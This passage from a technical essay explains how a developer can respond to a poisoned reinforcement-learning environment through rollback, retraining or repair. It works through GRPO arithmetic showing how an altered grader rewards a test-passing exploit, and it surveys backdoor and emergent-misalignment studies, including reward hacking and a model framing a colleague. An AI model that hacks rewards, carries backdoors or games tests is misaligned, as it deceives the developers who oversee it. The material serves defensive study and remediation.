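# Rollback, partial retraining or targeted repair: choosing a response to a poisoned training environment

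## Poisoned training environments and the three ways to respond

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate selected example answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with a key or running submitted code against tests, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most open reasoning models now depend on this method, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on what happens when the check is wrong.

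An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools and files the model may use and the grader that turns each attempt into a reward. A single training run can use many environments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments containing about 2.2 million tasks. An environment is poisoned if its tasks or rewards teach behaviour the developer does not want. The model learns that behaviour through the same process as everything else, and deleting the environment afterwards does not undo what the model learned.

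A developer who discovers a poisoned training environment can return to a copy of the model saved before the poison and train forward again (rollback), rerun part of the training with the bad source removed or corrected (partial retraining), or keep the present model and try to fix it (targeted repair). The right choice depends on when the poison arrived and what it taught the model, and both depend on how a false reward gets into a model.

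### From a false reward to the weights

Suppose a coding environment consists of several hundred software projects, each with a bug report. The model reads the report, edits files, runs commands and submits a patch. The grader runs the project's tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. A rollout is one recorded attempt, from the first command to the submitted patch. Now suppose someone with access to the environment alters the grader so that it also returns 1 for a patch that hides the error message without fixing the bug. Correct fixes still receive a 1, so the grader appears to work normally.

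The policy is the model at a given training step, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. At each step, the training software samples several rollouts from the policy, grades them, and changes the weights, which are the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Every so often it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and, ideally, of everything else needed to resume the run exactly. The entry step is the first step at which the poison changes the weights.

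A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath work. It has no absolute standard of quality. It takes a group of G rollouts on the same task and compares each one with its siblings:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is its advantage. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, write the quantity that training then minimises, in simplified form, as

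L(θ) = −(1/G) Σ A_i log π_θ(y_i | x)

where x is the task, y_i the rollout, and π_θ(y_i | x) the probability that the policy with weights θ gives to that rollout. Lowering L makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less so. Real implementations add limits on how far one step can move the policy. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so the update cannot separate the dishonest edit from the sensible file-reading that came before it.

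Suppose a group of eight rollouts attempts a hard bug. Seven try to fix the fault and fail, and the eighth hides the error message. The seven get a reward of 0 and the eighth gets 1, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The exploit's advantage is therefore about +2.65, and each honest failure gets about −0.38. The exploit's advantage is the largest possible in a group of eight, because the size of an advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1), where G is the group size, and √7 is about 2.65. Zarov and colleagues use this limit in tuning their own variant of the algorithm.

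With the original grader, all eight rewards would have been 0, so all eight advantages would also have been 0 and the group would not have changed the weights. The training signal from this task therefore comes entirely from the altered grader.

The total reinforcement of the exploit rises and then falls as more rollouts use it. If a share p of the eight rollouts use the exploit and the rest fail, the advantages of the exploiting rollouts add up to 8√(p(1 − p)). This sum is 2.65 for one exploiting rollout, peaks at 4 for four, returns to 2.65 for seven, and is 0 for eight. Once every rollout uses the exploit, the environment no longer reinforces it, but doesn't discourage it either.

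One group is an illustration, not a forecast, because the exploit's advantage depends on how the other rollouts score. On an easier bug, where three rollouts fix the fault, one hides the message and four fail, the exploit and the honest fixes each get an advantage of +1. If seven rollouts succeed honestly and the eighth cheats, all the advantages are zero. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training two small models on arithmetic with a grader that also rewarded any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake code with invented outputs, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct grader (as reported by Gupta and Joshi). When it was "Certainly", the model opened with the word, mostly kept reasoning properly, and levelled off at 64.3%. Phrases that were rare at the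 start and tended to accompany wrong answers disappeared, because honest answers also earned reward. Random grading errors mostly slowed learning.

The danger of a false reward depends on how often the model already finds the exploit by chance and on whether honest attempts at the same tasks earn reward. An attacker who can edit the grader can presumably arrange both, by rewarding something the model already does occasionally, on tasks it rarely solves.

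### What the model may have learned

The mildest outcome is a visible habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which by accident scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread beyond it, and during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Such a habit is easy to measure with a word count. Hiding error messages in coding tasks would also be a habit if the misbehavior went no further.

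Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's character broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The prompts included hints about ways to pass the tests anyway. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating in about 100% of attempts by the end of the 24 training steps, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to code. In one test, the model played a trading assistant that could gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. In the runs where the model never learned to cheat, its behavior did not worsen in this way.

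A backdoor is harder to see than either, because the unwanted behaviour appears only in the presence of a particular cue, the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that in a model that acts as an agent, this behaviour can be a terminal command or a tool call as well as text. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor through reinforcement learning with about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training data. They did not alter the grader, so a developer who audited only graders would have missed the poison. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the poisoned prompts mixed with maths problems produced harmful output for 67.1% of triggered requests, compared with 15.6% for the same model trained on the clean problems alone. Without the trigger, the two models were nearly indistinguishable, with safety scores of 33.2 and 33.5 and general accuracy of 65.0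 and 64.7.

The line between a change of character and a backdoor is blurry. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. That rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string. The formatting of the bad examples had become a trigger, although nobody had planted one. Reinforcement learning may behave differently from the supervised fine-tuning used here, but a poisoned environment is usually mixed with many clean ones, and this kind of dilution hid the problem in the experiment.

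### Accident and sabotage

In the running case someone altered the grader on purpose, but most of the public record concerns mistakes, partly because they are so common. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. On 22.4% of the tasks, the weaker attacker got the tests to accept a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. The stronger attacker did so on 57.8%. Rajan also examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests and gone into a public training set, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong. Developers have begun to report such flaws in their own environments. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents recovering leaked solutions.

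There is less public evidence of sabotage than of accidental flaws. Anyone can measure a flawed test suite in a public environment, but a saboteur has reason to keep quiet, and a developer who finds a bad grader may be unable to tell malice from carelessness. Much of the public information on deliberate poisoning comes from researchers attacking their own models or concerns other stages of training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to malicious code running on a victim's machine. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a real campaign, but its target is the web text that AI companies scrape.

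Accidental flaws can teach a developer a good deal about how sabotage works, because the update rule responds to rewards in the same way whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate. They are less informative about the aftermath. An accidental flaw teaches whatever exploit the policy happens to find, and sometimes it teaches almost nothing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined errors that shipped with a deployed test suite and found that their effect on held-out problems was 0.20 percentage points. An attacker chooses the behaviour and can design it to pass the developer's tests, so experience with accidents probably makes repair look easier than it would be after a competent attack.

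### What each response changes

Say the run lasts 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every 50, the altered grader first affects the weights at step 620, and the developer finds out after the run has finished.

In a rollback, the developer loads the checkpoint from step 600 and gives up everything the model learned afterwards, most of which was good. In partial retraining, the developer reruns some of the training with the grader restored or the environment left out. In targeted repair, the developer keeps the weights from step 1,000 and modifies them, which can be done through corrective training, unlearning or direct edits to the weights. Corrective training is further training on good examples or in repaired environments. Unlearning is a family of methods meant to remove the influence of chosen data without starting over.

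Rollback and partial retraining usually go together, because replaying the same environments from step 600 would teach the exploit again, and retraining needs weights to start from. The developer would ordinarily take the weights from step 600 and run the remaining 400 steps on the corrected mixture. Running the same corrected environments from step 1,000 would instead be a targeted repair, because the model at that step has already learned to hide error messages.

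### The standard of success

The fair comparison for a repaired model is the clean model that the same training would have produced without the poison. Guo and colleagues trained such a model on clean problems alone, and it still produced harmful output for 15.6% of triggered requests. A repair that brought the poisoned model down to that level would have undone the attack, even if 15.6% is still too high. The same standard applies to skills. The clean model's general accuracy rose from 61.1 to 64.7 during training, so a repair that lost that gain would fall short.

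Training "without the poison" can mean fixing the poisoned tasks, as Jose and Stastny did by patching the flaws in their coding problems, or leaving them out, as Guo and colleagues did with their poisoned prompts. For the altered grader, the patched version seems the better standard because the developer wanted the model to learn from those bugs. Training also involves chance, so the same clean setup can produce different models. The five cheating runs that Jose and Stastny trained under one set of conditions had misalignment scores from 0.25 to 0.36. A repaired model is therefore better judged by whether it falls within the spread of clean runs than by whether it matches one of them.

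Removing the poisoned rollouts from the training record would not recover the clean model. Zarov and colleagues sampled environments according to how fast scores on them were changing. Under such a scheme, an environment with a newly discovered exploit would draw extra attempts, and the model would train less often on clean tasks. Only a rerun would show what would have happened without the poison, and a developer able to rerun everything would have little need for a repair.

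### What the developer is assumed to know

All three responses first require scoping, the investigation that establishes what the poison touched. Scoping should produce a list of suspect environments, the affected versions of each, and the dates those versions were in use, so that the developer can work out the entry step. The list needs versions as well as names because environments can change during a run. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during theirs and added some environments partway through, so "the coding environment" may refer to a dozen different programs.

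Dates can be wrong because people tend to notice a behaviour well after it begins. OpenAI first saw the goblin pattern clearly in November but says it may have started earlier, and the company had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. The list can also be too short because the poison entered training before any of the environments on it. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that cheating in as little as 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples could resurface during later reinforcement learning, although Gupta and Joshi report that only two of the six models primed this way adopted the cheating. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that fired at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning with clean data and rewards then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs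 like those in training. A developer who assumed the poison entered when the behaviour first appeared would blame a clean environment and roll back to a checkpoint that already contained the backdoor.

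## Rolling back to a checkpoint saved before the poison

A developer who rolls back needs to know when the environment was poisoned, but not what the model learned as a result. The restored weights were never trained with the altered grader, so rolling back removes everything the model learned from it, including behaviour that no test would have caught. However, the developer has to repeat all the training done since the checkpoint.

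Suppose a developer plans a 10,000-step reinforcement learning run that costs 100 units, or one unit per 100 steps, and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. At step 9,000, someone discovers that the coding environment's grader has been altered and accepts patches that merely hide the error message. If the altered grader first changed the weights at step 7,200, the last clean checkpoint is from step 7,000, and getting back to step 9,000 means redoing 2,000 steps, which costs 20 units. If it first changed them at step 700, the developer has to restart from step 500 and redo 8,500 steps, which costs 85 units. The remaining 1,000 steps cost another 10 units either way.

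It is much worse to restart from a checkpoint that is too late than from one that is too early. Restarting one checkpoint too early wastes 5 units. Restarting from step 7,000 when the poison entered at step 700 wastes 20 units and produces a poisoned model that everyone believes is clean. When the logs leave the entry step in doubt, it makes sense to pick the earlier checkpoint.

### Finding the entry step

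The developer has to identify the training step at which the poison entered from the training records, not from the date when someone noticed the behaviour. In the goblin case, OpenAI found the responsible reward by comparing rollouts that mentioned the creatures with rollouts on the same task that did not. If a grader was altered, the developer would use the environment's version log to find when the altered version went live, then look for the first update that used its rewards.

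A poisoned rollout can be generated some time before it affects the weights. Large systems often generate rollouts and train at the same time, so the trainer uses rollouts from a slightly older policy. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system at Apple that tags every rollout with the model version that produced it and typically lets the trainer use rollouts up to 32 versions old. With that setting, a poisoned rollout generated just before step 7,000 could first affect the weights just after that step. The checkpoint from step 7,000 would then hold clean weights, but poisoned rollouts would be waiting in the queue. RLAX periodically saves rollouts to permanent storage along with the weights, so restoring the checkpoint without removing the poisoned rollouts could reintroduce the poison.

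An altered grader can also be live for a while without affecting training, because it returns the same rewards as the original until some rollout hides an error message. If the developer kept the submitted patches, they can run the restored grader over them to find the first reward that changes. That may justify a later checkpoint, which leaves less training to repeat. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for a different purpose. AI agents supervising a reinforcement learning run can test a change to a reward rule on stored attempts that the old rule had scored wrongly or correctly before they make the change. Regrading cannot find poisoned prompts like those of Guo and colleagues, whose attack did not change the grader. For such an attack, the entry step is the first update that included a suspect prompt.

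### Choosing the checkpoint

The best checkpoint to roll back to may have been deleted. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the training of six open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. During pretraining, the software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted older ones over time, keeping one roughly every 5,000 steps. If the developer in the example had kept only every 5,000th step and the poison entered at step 7,200, training would have to restart from step 5,000, and the total for the rollback would double from 20 units to 40.

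Keeping every checkpoint also takes a lot of storage. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 GB, so twenty checkpoints of that size, as in the example run, would need about 15 TB, not counting the optimizer's records. Saving checkpoints more often does not help if the old ones are deleted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large agentic run that saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a trainer failure meant repeating at most two steps. But rolling back a poison that goes unnoticed for weeks requires checkpoints that are weeks old.

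A checkpoint saved before the grader was altered can still be poisoned if a copy of the poison reached the model through earlier training data or a parent model.

### Restoring the rest of the training state

The weights are only part of what a run carries from one step to the next. Tang and colleagues write the state after a restart as

(θ_b, z_b, c ⊕ δ)

where θ_b is the weights from checkpoint b and z_b is the runtime state from the same checkpoint, which covers the optimizer, the trainer, the rollouts and the position in the data. The configuration c is the current one, and δ is the change the developer wants to make, such as a corrected grader.

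The optimizer matters because it remembers old gradients. The AdamW optimizer, which Tang and colleagues and the K2 Team both use, keeps two running averages for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g is the current gradient, and the size of each update is roughly proportional to m/√v. Tang and colleagues set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999 in one of their setups, so a gradient's share of m halves about every 7 steps and its share of v about every 690. Suppose the developer loads the weights from step 7,000 but keeps the optimizer state from step 9,000. The first few updates will partly follow the direction of the poisoned run, and the poisoned gradients will influence the step sizes for many hundreds of steps. This probably carries over little of the poisoned run's behaviour, but it is easy to avoid if the checkpoint includes the optimizer state. If that state is missing,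 the developer can reset it. The K2 Team deliberately did this when it changed its data mixture halfway through pretraining, and raised the learning rate gradually over the next 1,000 steps.

RLAX snapshots record the state of the random number generators and the run's position in its prompt mixture, so a restarted run selects exactly the same prompts. After a rollback, the new run therefore gets the same tasks in the same order as the old one, which makes it easier to see what the poison changed.

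Environment versions need different treatment, because the developer doesn't want all the old ones back. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments every one to three days during training and kept merging fixes. Returning every environment to its state at step 7,000 would reproduce the original conditions most closely, but it would also bring back flaws the developer has since fixed. The formula above keeps the later fixes by using the current configuration. That seems better, provided the developer has checked that none of the later changes came from whoever altered the grader.

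Some parts of the system learn alongside the policy. If the developer kept training a reward model on the policy's outputs, the version from step 9,000 has learned from poisoned rollouts, so the developer must restore the version from step 7,000 too. The same applies to any separate model that estimates expected reward and any record the task sampler keeps of past scores.

Finally, the developer has to cancel unfinished rollouts. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system that runs the agent and its sandbox, the isolated computer in which it works, outside the training job, so that after an interruption the job can reconnect and carry on where it stopped. That is useful after a crash, but after a rollback the clean model would be continuing a half-finished attempt by the poisoned one. The rollout should instead start again from the original prompt, as it does in Beam's software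 when a hardware failure interrupts it.

### Replacing the environment and training forward

After restoring the checkpoint, the developer installs the corrected environment, or leaves it out, and resumes training. Zarov and colleagues found that closing one route to an undeserved reward often shifted the cheating to another. After they removed leaked solutions from one coding environment, 24 of 66 attempts in an audit obtained the solution a different way. A rerun on a badly corrected environment could therefore use all the compute of a full rerun and still teach the model a new exploit.

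Repeated rollbacks can use up a large share of a run. Tang and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent control of a reinforcement learning run with a budget of 273 steps. The agent rolled back four times and spent 122 steps, or 44.7% of the budget, revisiting earlier positions, so it reached only step 151. Their own system reversed four of its changes without returning to a checkpoint and reached step 273 on the same budget.

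The same system also corrected faulty graders while training continued. In a run on mathematics problems, it made four corrections, the last at step 38, and accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2% by step 64. An otherwise similar run with no changes fell to 56.1%. The system had also added a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier policy, so the improvement cannot be credited to the grader fixes alone. Fixing a grader without rolling back seems to work well enough when the concern is accuracy. However, Tang and colleagues did not check for habits left over from the faulty grader, and the corrected run kept every update made using it.

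### Exact replay with a log

In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, a developer can remove chosen examples, rerun the training, and get exactly the weights it would have produced without them, rather than merely similar ones. Abdullah X (2025) did this for fine-tuning in *Unlearning at Scale*, and the weights matched bit for bit.

The method depends on a log that the developer starts before training. The software processes examples in small groups called microbatches and combines the gradients from several of them before each update. For every microbatch, the log stores 32 bytes: eight for a tag that identifies the examples and their order, eight for a random seed, four for the learning rate, four for the update number, two for the microbatch size, two to mark whether the microbatch completes an update, and four for a checksum. A separate file lists the examples in full. For a model with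 2.8 billion parameters, the log and the list took up 4.1 MB in total, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint.

The replay then works as follows:

1. Find the first update that any unwanted example touched, and load the latest checkpoint from before it.
2. Build a new copy of the data without the unwanted examples.
3. For each microbatch in the log, reset the random number generators to the recorded seed and set the recorded learning rate.
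4. Fill the microbatch in its original order, with a dummy of zero weight wherever an unwanted example stood.
5. Add up the losses and update the weights at the recorded points, skipping any update that would rest on dummies alone.

The losses have to be summed because an average would divide by a smaller number after an example was removed, changing the influence of the others. The dummies keep every microbatch the same shape. On the smallest model, Abdullah X also tried removing the examples without adding dummies and, separately, repacking the remaining examples into full microbatches. Both gave different weights in all four tests, although all three methods trained on the same remaining examples. So even here, "the model without the poison" depends on how the developer fills the gaps.

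Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that left out the same examples. For Pythia 160M, the two models matched exactly in four tests, which removed 0.1% of the examples from early in the run, 1% from the middle, 1% from late in the run, and a random 5%. They also matched for Pythia 2.8B with a random 5% removed, across all 2,775,208,960 parameters, and for Llama 3.2 1B with 400 of 4,000 examples removed. The optimizer states matched as well. The replay and the comparison run shared much of their code, so these tests would not have revealed a bug common to both.

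All of these runs used a single GPU with fixed software and settings. *Unlearning at Scale* does not demonstrate the method on several GPUs, where the order of the arithmetic is harder to control because the machines combine their results over a network. The runs also continued training existing models only briefly, with 1,266 updates for Pythia 2.8B. A developer who did not keep the log from the start generally cannot reconstruct it later.

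Exact weights are not a direct measure of behaviour. When Abdullah X tested the Llama model on the removed examples, it scored almost the same before and after their removal. The model may never have learned much from those examples, but there were no scores from before the fine-tuning to check this.

### How the position of the poison sets the cost

How much training a replay saves depends almost entirely on how early the first bad example appears. The Pythia 160M runs had 1,266 updates and a checkpoint every 250. Removing 1% of the examples from late in the run meant restarting from update 750 and replaying 40.8% of the training. Removing the same number from the middle meant replaying 80.3%. Removing a random 5% meant restarting from the beginning. The same was true on Pythia 2.8B, where a random 5% first affected update 2, and the replay took 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183 for the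 original run.

This follows from a short calculation. Suppose k poisoned steps fall at random along a run, and measure their positions from 0 to 1. The chance that all of them come after some point t is (1 − t)^k, so the average position of the earliest is

∫₀¹ (1 − t)^k dt = 1/(k + 1)

Even with a checkpoint saved just before the first poisoned step, the developer has to redo everything from that step on. With k poisoned steps scattered through the run, that averages k/(k + 1) of it, which is half the run for one poisoned step, 90% for nine and 95.2% for 20. In the example run, if nine poisoned steps were scattered over the first 9,000, the earliest would fall at about step 900 on average. The developer would then have to restart from step 500, just as if the poison had entered at step 700.

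A poisoned environment usually affects far more than nine steps. If a run draws 128 tasks per step evenly from 147 environments, any one environment appears in about 58% of steps. If an environment was bad from the start, rollback therefore discards practically the whole run. Rollback discards the most training when the poison was there early, and the number of poisoned tasks hardly matters after the first few. It discards little when someone altered a good environment late in training and the version log shows when.

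### Why reinforcement learning cannot be replayed exactly

Abdullah X's method works because the training examples are fixed before the run, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples. From step 7,201 onwards, every rollout in every environment came from a policy that the altered grader had changed. The developer could keep the recorded rollouts and blank out those from the coding environment, but the rest would still show the influence of the poison. For instance, the model may have started hiding error messages in another environment whose tests were too weak to detect it.

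Reusing old rollouts also poses a mathematical problem. When a rollout comes from a different policy than the one in training, the usual correction is to weight it by the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give it. For a whole rollout, this ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the clean policy gives each token a probability just 1% higher than the poisoned policy did, the ratio over 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Practical algorithms limit the ratio token by token to keep training stable, but then the correction is no longer exact. The resulting error is tolerable for rollouts that are a few steps old, but it grows as the difference between the two policies increases.

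So the developer has to generate the rollouts again, and once a single token comes out differently, the rest of that rollout can differ too. That changes the rewards, the next update and all later rollouts. The 20 or 85 units in the example therefore cover both generating new rollouts and updating the weights.

The new run would differ from the old one even without the poison. Computers round when they add numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation in language model outputs to the number of requests a server processes together. The company's fix gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but its first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Rollout generation and training also tend to use different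 software, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a large gap between the probabilities that the two compute.

Environment failures also make a rerun differ from the original run, because the same failures will not occur in the same places. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a coding model's early rollouts, in which roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Repairs later brought the error rate below 1%.

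Engineers have made good progress on making the arithmetic reproducible. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the trainer match the rollout probabilities bit for bit, with rollouts taking 3% longer per token than usual. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes similar software for pretraining, post-training and everyday use. On a much smaller scale, *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports nine pairs of runs on simple control tasks and Atari games. In each pair, one run used a single process and the other kept the environments separate, and both ended with identical weights.

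This kind of precision lets the developer test the restoration, though it does not recover the lost clean run. The weights contained no poison before step 7,200, so a replay from step 7,000 with the original environments should match the old run until then. If the two differ sooner, either the checkpoint is missing something or the poison arrived earlier than logged. The test also needs identical environment responses, so for now it is probably realistic only for the simpler environments in a mix.

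### Restarting before a loss spike

Developers already routinely roll back language models to recover from loss spikes, which are sudden jumps during pretraining in how badly the model predicts the next token. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that Google's PaLM 540B had about 20 such spikes. Each time, the team returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. OPT's developers, who were also training a large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

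Later projects automated this. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes software that skips the affected update and puts its data back into later batches at random. The K2 Team used a monitor that checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run when the loss stayed high. The largest model needed 40 rollbacks to checkpoints earlier than its latest one, the longest covering 4,217 steps in a pretraining run of 450,000. At one point the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. The loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past the spikes, but so did four later attempts from step 199,500, the checkpoint that had failed earlier.

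Loss spikes are a poor guide to poisoning because the data is often not at fault. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studied models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found that, for short-lived spikes, skipping the batch and restoring the optimizer only postponed the next spike, and concluded that the model's weights or the optimizer's state were part of the cause. Putting the data back, as in *Every FLOP Counts*, is reasonable after a spike but would be disastrous with a poisoned environment. Spikes are also easy to notice, so the developer seldom has to go back far. An exploit raises the measured reward, which looks like progress, and the loss may show no sign of it for thousands of steps. Still, rollbacks after spikes show that loading an old checkpoint and resuming training is ordinary engineering, even for very large models.

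### Returning a product to an earlier model

While the rerun is under way, the developer must still choose which model to offer users. The best-known precedent is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered users and went along with their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

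The cause was probably accidental and lay at least partly in the rewards. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

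OpenAI could act within days because it had a finished earlier model to restore. Restoring it removed the bad behaviour without any retraining, but also removed whatever the update had improved. Companies do not always roll back. When GPT-5.5 turned out to have the same habit of mentioning goblins, OpenAI kept the model in its coding product and added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

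The GPT-4o case shows how quickly a company can withdraw behaviour that arrived with the latest update and that users can see. It does not test the harder part of a rollback, which is retraining from the checkpoint without the bad reward. Returning to the previous version would not have removed a poison that was already in it, and users would have had no visible problem to report if a backdoor had been waiting for a rare trigger.

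## How a poison spreads, fades or is copied after it enters

If the altered grader first changed the weights at step 700, the model trained for another 8,300 steps before anyone noticed, compared with 1,800 if the grader entered at step 7,200. This difference determines how much training a rollback would discard. It also affects the state of the weights at step 9,000, because later training can weaken the poisoned behaviour, leave it alone or strengthen it. Text that the model wrote in the meantime can carry the behaviour into other models.

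### Fading under clean training

Clean data mixed in with the poison does little to dilute it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included a few poisoned documents, which were designed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

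Clean data that comes after the poison weakens it more. The same team took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model near the end of its pretraining, trained it on five batches of text that taught it to switch to German after a trigger, and finished the pretraining on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. Right after the poisoning, the model also sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly stopped this. An early poison may therefore be weaker by the time it is discovered, and also harder to find by accident.

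A backdoor's initial success rate is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of spacing the poison, and all three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first. The backdoors then faded at different speeds, and one that dropped faster than another early on had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps.

The most encouraging result comes from supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The order of the examples also mattered, though the team could not explain why. Twenty poisoned examples at the start left some of the backdoor in place, but twenty after the clean examples did not create one.

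Poison that enters late in training sometimes has little effect, because many runs lower the learning rate towards the end. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate this way, poisoned examples at the end had much less effect than under a constant rate. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success fell from 90 to 20 as they raised the learning rate sixteenfold. A run that was still at its full learning rate when the altered grader was introduced doesn't have this protection.

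### Backdoors that outlast later stages

Whether a poison fades seems to depend a lot on whether later training touches the behaviour. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Three of the four attacks survived. Models still wrote gibberish after the trigger (in up to 100% of cases), repeated private prompts, and favoured the products and false facts the poison had promoted. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

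The fourth attack taught models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but it had no measurable effect after the later safety training. The main reason is probably that this training also used harmful requests, but paired them with acceptable answers. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that their models were too weak to learn the attack properly. The models still did not return to normal. With the trigger present, they often produced incoherent text, which a safety classifier does not count as harmful.

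*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closer to the developer's situation because its pipeline ends with reinforcement learning. The team poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the models through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on command-line tasks. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts issued the attacker's command. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Smaller models ended lower, at 51.9% for 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for 0.6 billion.

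Those figures are for the most durable version of the attack. With a different trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ended with a success rate of 10.5%. With the original trigger but a different way of writing the poisoned documents, the rate was only 3.2%. The success rate was also low straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the backdoor appeared. A developer who tested that checkpoint before rolling back to it could easily have judged it clean. Ordinary skill tests would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the finished poisoned models did about as well on clean commands as the unpoisoned one.

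Broad tendencies can be just as durable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used pretraining text to make some models more aligned and others less aligned, and later fine-tuned the finished models on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training.

### When reinforcement learning makes a residue grow

Under reinforcement learning, the rewards largely decide whether a leftover behaviour grows. *Beam Model Technical Report* borrows an equation from population genetics to predict this. If a behaviour appears in a share p of rollouts, its log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), change at the rate

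dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · p(1 − p)

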